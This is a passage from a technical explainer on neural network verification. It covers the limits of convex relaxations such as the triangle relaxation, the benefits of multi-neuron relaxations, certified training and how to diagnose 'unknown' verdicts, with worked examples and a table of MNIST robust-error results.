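On the unit square, y′ also equals max(a, b), and even interval arithmetic gives its exact range. The inner sum lies in [0, 2], so the outer ReLU and y′ both lie in [0, 1]. But on the smaller square where a and b are at most 0.5, the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 0.75, while the true maximum is 0.5.

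Clipping the output like this doesn't help with an open query. To clip at 1 without changing the function, one must already know that its maximum is 1. Clipping at 1.2 makes y ≤ 1.2 trivial to prove, but the proof then covers only the clipped network.

### How much the barrier costs in practice

A loose bound on a toy function may not matter for real networks. To find out whether it does, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, computed the tightest bounds the triangle relaxation can give. They showed that CROWN and many other methods of the time can at best match these bounds. If the bounds are too loose to prove a property, a better algorithm for the triangle relaxation can't help.

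For each image, computing the best bound requires solving two linear programs per hidden neuron, and more for the output. The experiments ran on a cluster with 1,000 processor nodes and took more than 22 years of processor time. Salman and colleagues compared the results with Wong and Kolter's fast triangle-type bound and with an exact MILP solver limited to one hour.

The table shows part of their results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. "Robust error" is the share of test images that the network gets wrong after some allowed change to the pixels. Finding violations raises the lower limit on this share, and proving images robust brings down the upper limit.

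| Training | Largest change per pixel | Error on unchanged images | Robust error at least | At most (MILP) | At most (best triangle bound) | At most (fast bound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 2.05% | 10.16% | 13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 2.05% | 20.43% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 3.33% | 16.25% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| For provability | 0.1 | 4.09% | 14.45% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

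For the network trained on attacked images, MILP proved 65.6% of the test images robust, and the best triangle bound proved 38.4%. So at least 27% of the test images are provably robust with MILP but not with any method limited to the triangle. The best triangle bound proved only about 10 percentage points more images robust than the fast bound.

Another test used ten images from each data set to estimate the largest change that leaves a classification intact. For MNIST networks with ordinary training or training on attacked images, the triangle bounds guaranteed a radius 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest successful change found by an attack. Some of that gap may arise because the attack does not always find the smallest change that would succeed.

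Salman and colleagues name three sources of the error. The relaxation treats the neurons of a layer as if each could take any value in its own interval, regardless of the others. Loose intervals in early layers make later intervals looser. Every unstable neuron also adds its own error. Salman and colleagues suggest splitting unstable neurons as one way past the barrier, and α,β-CROWN and several other leading verifiers now do this.

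One can also tighten the relaxation of a single neuron. The triangle relates a neuron's output only to its weighted sum, but *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) relates it to the individual inputs of that sum. In the running example, this gives the inequality ReLU(a − b) ≤ 1 − b, which served as a cutting plane earlier, and lowers the bound on y from 1.5 to 1. On a standard set of test networks, a fast algorithm based on this relaxation did better than the strongest possible algorithm based on the triangle.

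### Treating whole layers jointly

A multi-neuron relaxation encloses the inputs and outputs of several neurons in one convex region. The tightest layer-by-layer version uses the smallest convex region for a whole layer. This version is exact for the running example on every box, but Mao, Zhang and Vechev prove in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) that it cannot be exact for every network.

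Their construction needs only one input x between −1 and 1. The first layer computes

u₁ = ReLU(x + 1) and u₂ = ReLU(x)

As x rises, the pair (u₁, u₂) moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0), turns, and continues to (2, 1). The rest of the network computes

y = |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 0.5|

with two ReLUs for each absolute value. On the bent path, y is never below 0.5. But any convex region that contains the path also contains the straight line between its ends, and the midpoint of that line is (1, 0.5), where y is 0. The relaxation therefore cannot prove y ≥ 0.4, although this is true.

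Multiplying the output weights by a large number can make the error arbitrarily large, but it also widens the true output range. Mao and colleagues therefore also construct networks whose error is arbitrarily large relative to the true range. Their theorem holds for any input polytope with more than one point, and they extend it to activations such as the logistic function and tanh.

Mao and colleagues show that relaxing several layers jointly, so that the region captures how the later layers depend on x, also fails if the number of layers treated together is any fixed fraction below 1 of the network's depth. They separate the two halves of the network with extra layers that pass their values on unchanged. Suppose the original network has 5 layers and the relaxation may treat 90% of all layers at once. Adding 55 layers brings the total to 60, so the relaxation covers 54 at a time. No 54 consecutive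 layers reach from one half of the original network to the other, so the relaxation again loses the bend in the path.

A relaxation that treats all the layers jointly is exact, but *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* points out that computing it is no easier than solving the original verification problem.

One of the two remedies that Mao and colleagues offer is to add a clipping step to the end of the network, built from the exact minimum and maximum, which makes the layerwise relaxation exact on the chosen input set. They cite the theorem about max(a, b) to argue that single-neuron relaxations cannot achieve this. The comparison is unfair because their result concerns one fixed input set, while the theorem requires exactness on every box. On one fixed set, a nested clip like the one in y′ makes even interval analysis exact. The advantage of the multi-neuron relaxation is that it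 handles max(a, b) exactly on every box without clipping.

The other remedy is to split the input set until each part remains a convex polytope after every layer, which makes the layerwise relaxation exact on each part. The layerwise relaxation can need far fewer parts than the triangle relaxation. For a network that computes the maximum of d inputs, one part is enough, whereas splitting neurons until all are stable takes 2^(d−1) parts, or 512 for ten inputs. This comparison assumes that the verifier must compute the exact maximum. To prove a threshold with some margin, a verifier using the triangle relaxation could stop splitting earlier.

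Mao and colleagues leave practical algorithms to future work, since finding the smallest convex region for a whole layer takes a lot of computation. Some verifiers already use weaker multi-neuron relaxations. Mao and colleagues cite a 2022 verifier by Ferrari and colleagues that performed better overall when it applied such a relaxation before splitting.

### Training a network so that proofs succeed

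The network in the last row of the robust-error table is much easier to verify than the others. The exact solver settled every image within its time limit, and the best triangle bound came within 3 percentage points of the exact answer. This network is easier to verify because of certified training, which uses a relaxation to compute an upper bound on the loss over all allowed changes to an input, and minimises that bound instead of the ordinary loss. The network ends up with weights for which the relaxation is fairly tight.

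The drawback is lower accuracy. Trained for a change of 0.1 per pixel, this network misclassified 4.09% of the unchanged digits, compared with 3.33% for the network trained on attacked images. When Salman and colleagues trained the same small architecture for larger changes, the error on unchanged digits rose to 16% at 0.2, 39% at 0.3 and 68% at 0.4. For the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, Baader and colleagues reported that the best result of 2019 was 49% accuracy, with robustness proved for 32% of the images at a change of 8/255 per pixel. Ordinary classifiers at the time were more than 95% accurate.

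That result came from training with intervals, the loosest relaxation. In 2023, Baader and colleagues noted that all the leading methods were still based on intervals. They cite a study by Jovanović and colleagues, which found that tighter relaxations make the training problem harder to optimise. But intervals also restrict the network more. According to work that Mao and colleagues cite, interval bounds are good only if training strongly constrains the signs of the weights. This makes sense because interval arithmetic loses little precision when a network's contributions rarely cancel, but such a network also has fewer ways to fit the data.

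Mirman and colleagues suggest that their impossibility theorem helps to explain the low accuracy. That explanation is doubtful for tests at a fixed radius, because the theorem requires proofs at every radius up to half the distance between the points. If inputs from different classes are more than twice the test radius apart, some continuous function separates them with a positive margin, and the 2019 theorem shows that some network approximating that function has an interval proof. The obstacle is then the size of that network or the difficulty of finding it by training.

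Certified training does not guarantee that every proof succeeds either. Even α,β-CROWN failed to settle some queries about networks trained this way in the 2026 competition.

### What to do with an "unknown"

An "unknown" verdict on y ≤ c may mean that the property is false, so the first step is to look for a real counterexample. The first candidate is the input at which the relaxation's bound is largest. One runs the network on that input and then looks for larger outputs nearby, as Sherlock does with its local search. If any output is above c, the property is false.

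Suppose the property is y ≤ 1.2 and the network is

y = b + ReLU(a − b) − 0.1 · ReLU(a + b − 1)

with a and b between 0 and 1. The triangle relaxation gives the bound 1.4, at a = b = 1. The network's real output there is 0.9, so this counterexample is spurious. A local search that starts from this point lowers b and reaches the output 1 at a = 1, b = 0.

The true maximum lies between the largest output found, 1, and the bound, 1.4, so the margin is at most 0.2. The bound must drop by at least 0.2 for the proof to succeed. If the largest output found is almost equal to c, the margin is tiny or zero, and a method that only shrinks its error step by step may never finish.

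We can locate the loss by comparing each neuron's value in the relaxation with its real value on the counterexample, then multiplying the difference by the neuron's effect on the output. At a = b = 1, the relaxation gives ReLU(a − b) the value 0.5 instead of 0, but gives ReLU(a + b − 1) the correct value, 1. The whole difference between 1.4 and 0.9 comes from ReLU(a − b). Comparing the areas of the triangles would not have identified this neuron, because both neurons have the input interval [−1, 1] and so their triangles have equal areas.

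Splitting ReLU(a − b) lowers the bound to 1 in both cases and proves the property. Splitting ReLU(a + b − 1) does not help, because the bound stays at 1.4 when a + b is at least 1. The experiment by Demarchi and Guidotti suggests that, in a deep network, repeating the comparison after every split is better than choosing all the neurons in advance.

If the analysis ran on a merged network, it makes sense to run the same relaxation on the original network first. A much lower bound there means the merging caused the loss, and splitting ReLUs would be the wrong fix. If the loss is spread over hundreds of neurons, a few splits will not remove it, and a relaxation that treats neurons jointly or adjusts the slopes of its lines is more promising. Dividing the input box into smaller boxes suits networks with few inputs and properties that hold by a clear margin.

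If the margin is zero, one can split neurons until the analysis is exact, or ask whether a slightly weaker property would suffice. If proofs keep failing on one network even for properties with wide margins, retraining it to be easier to verify may take less effort than verifying the original, provided the loss of accuracy is acceptable.
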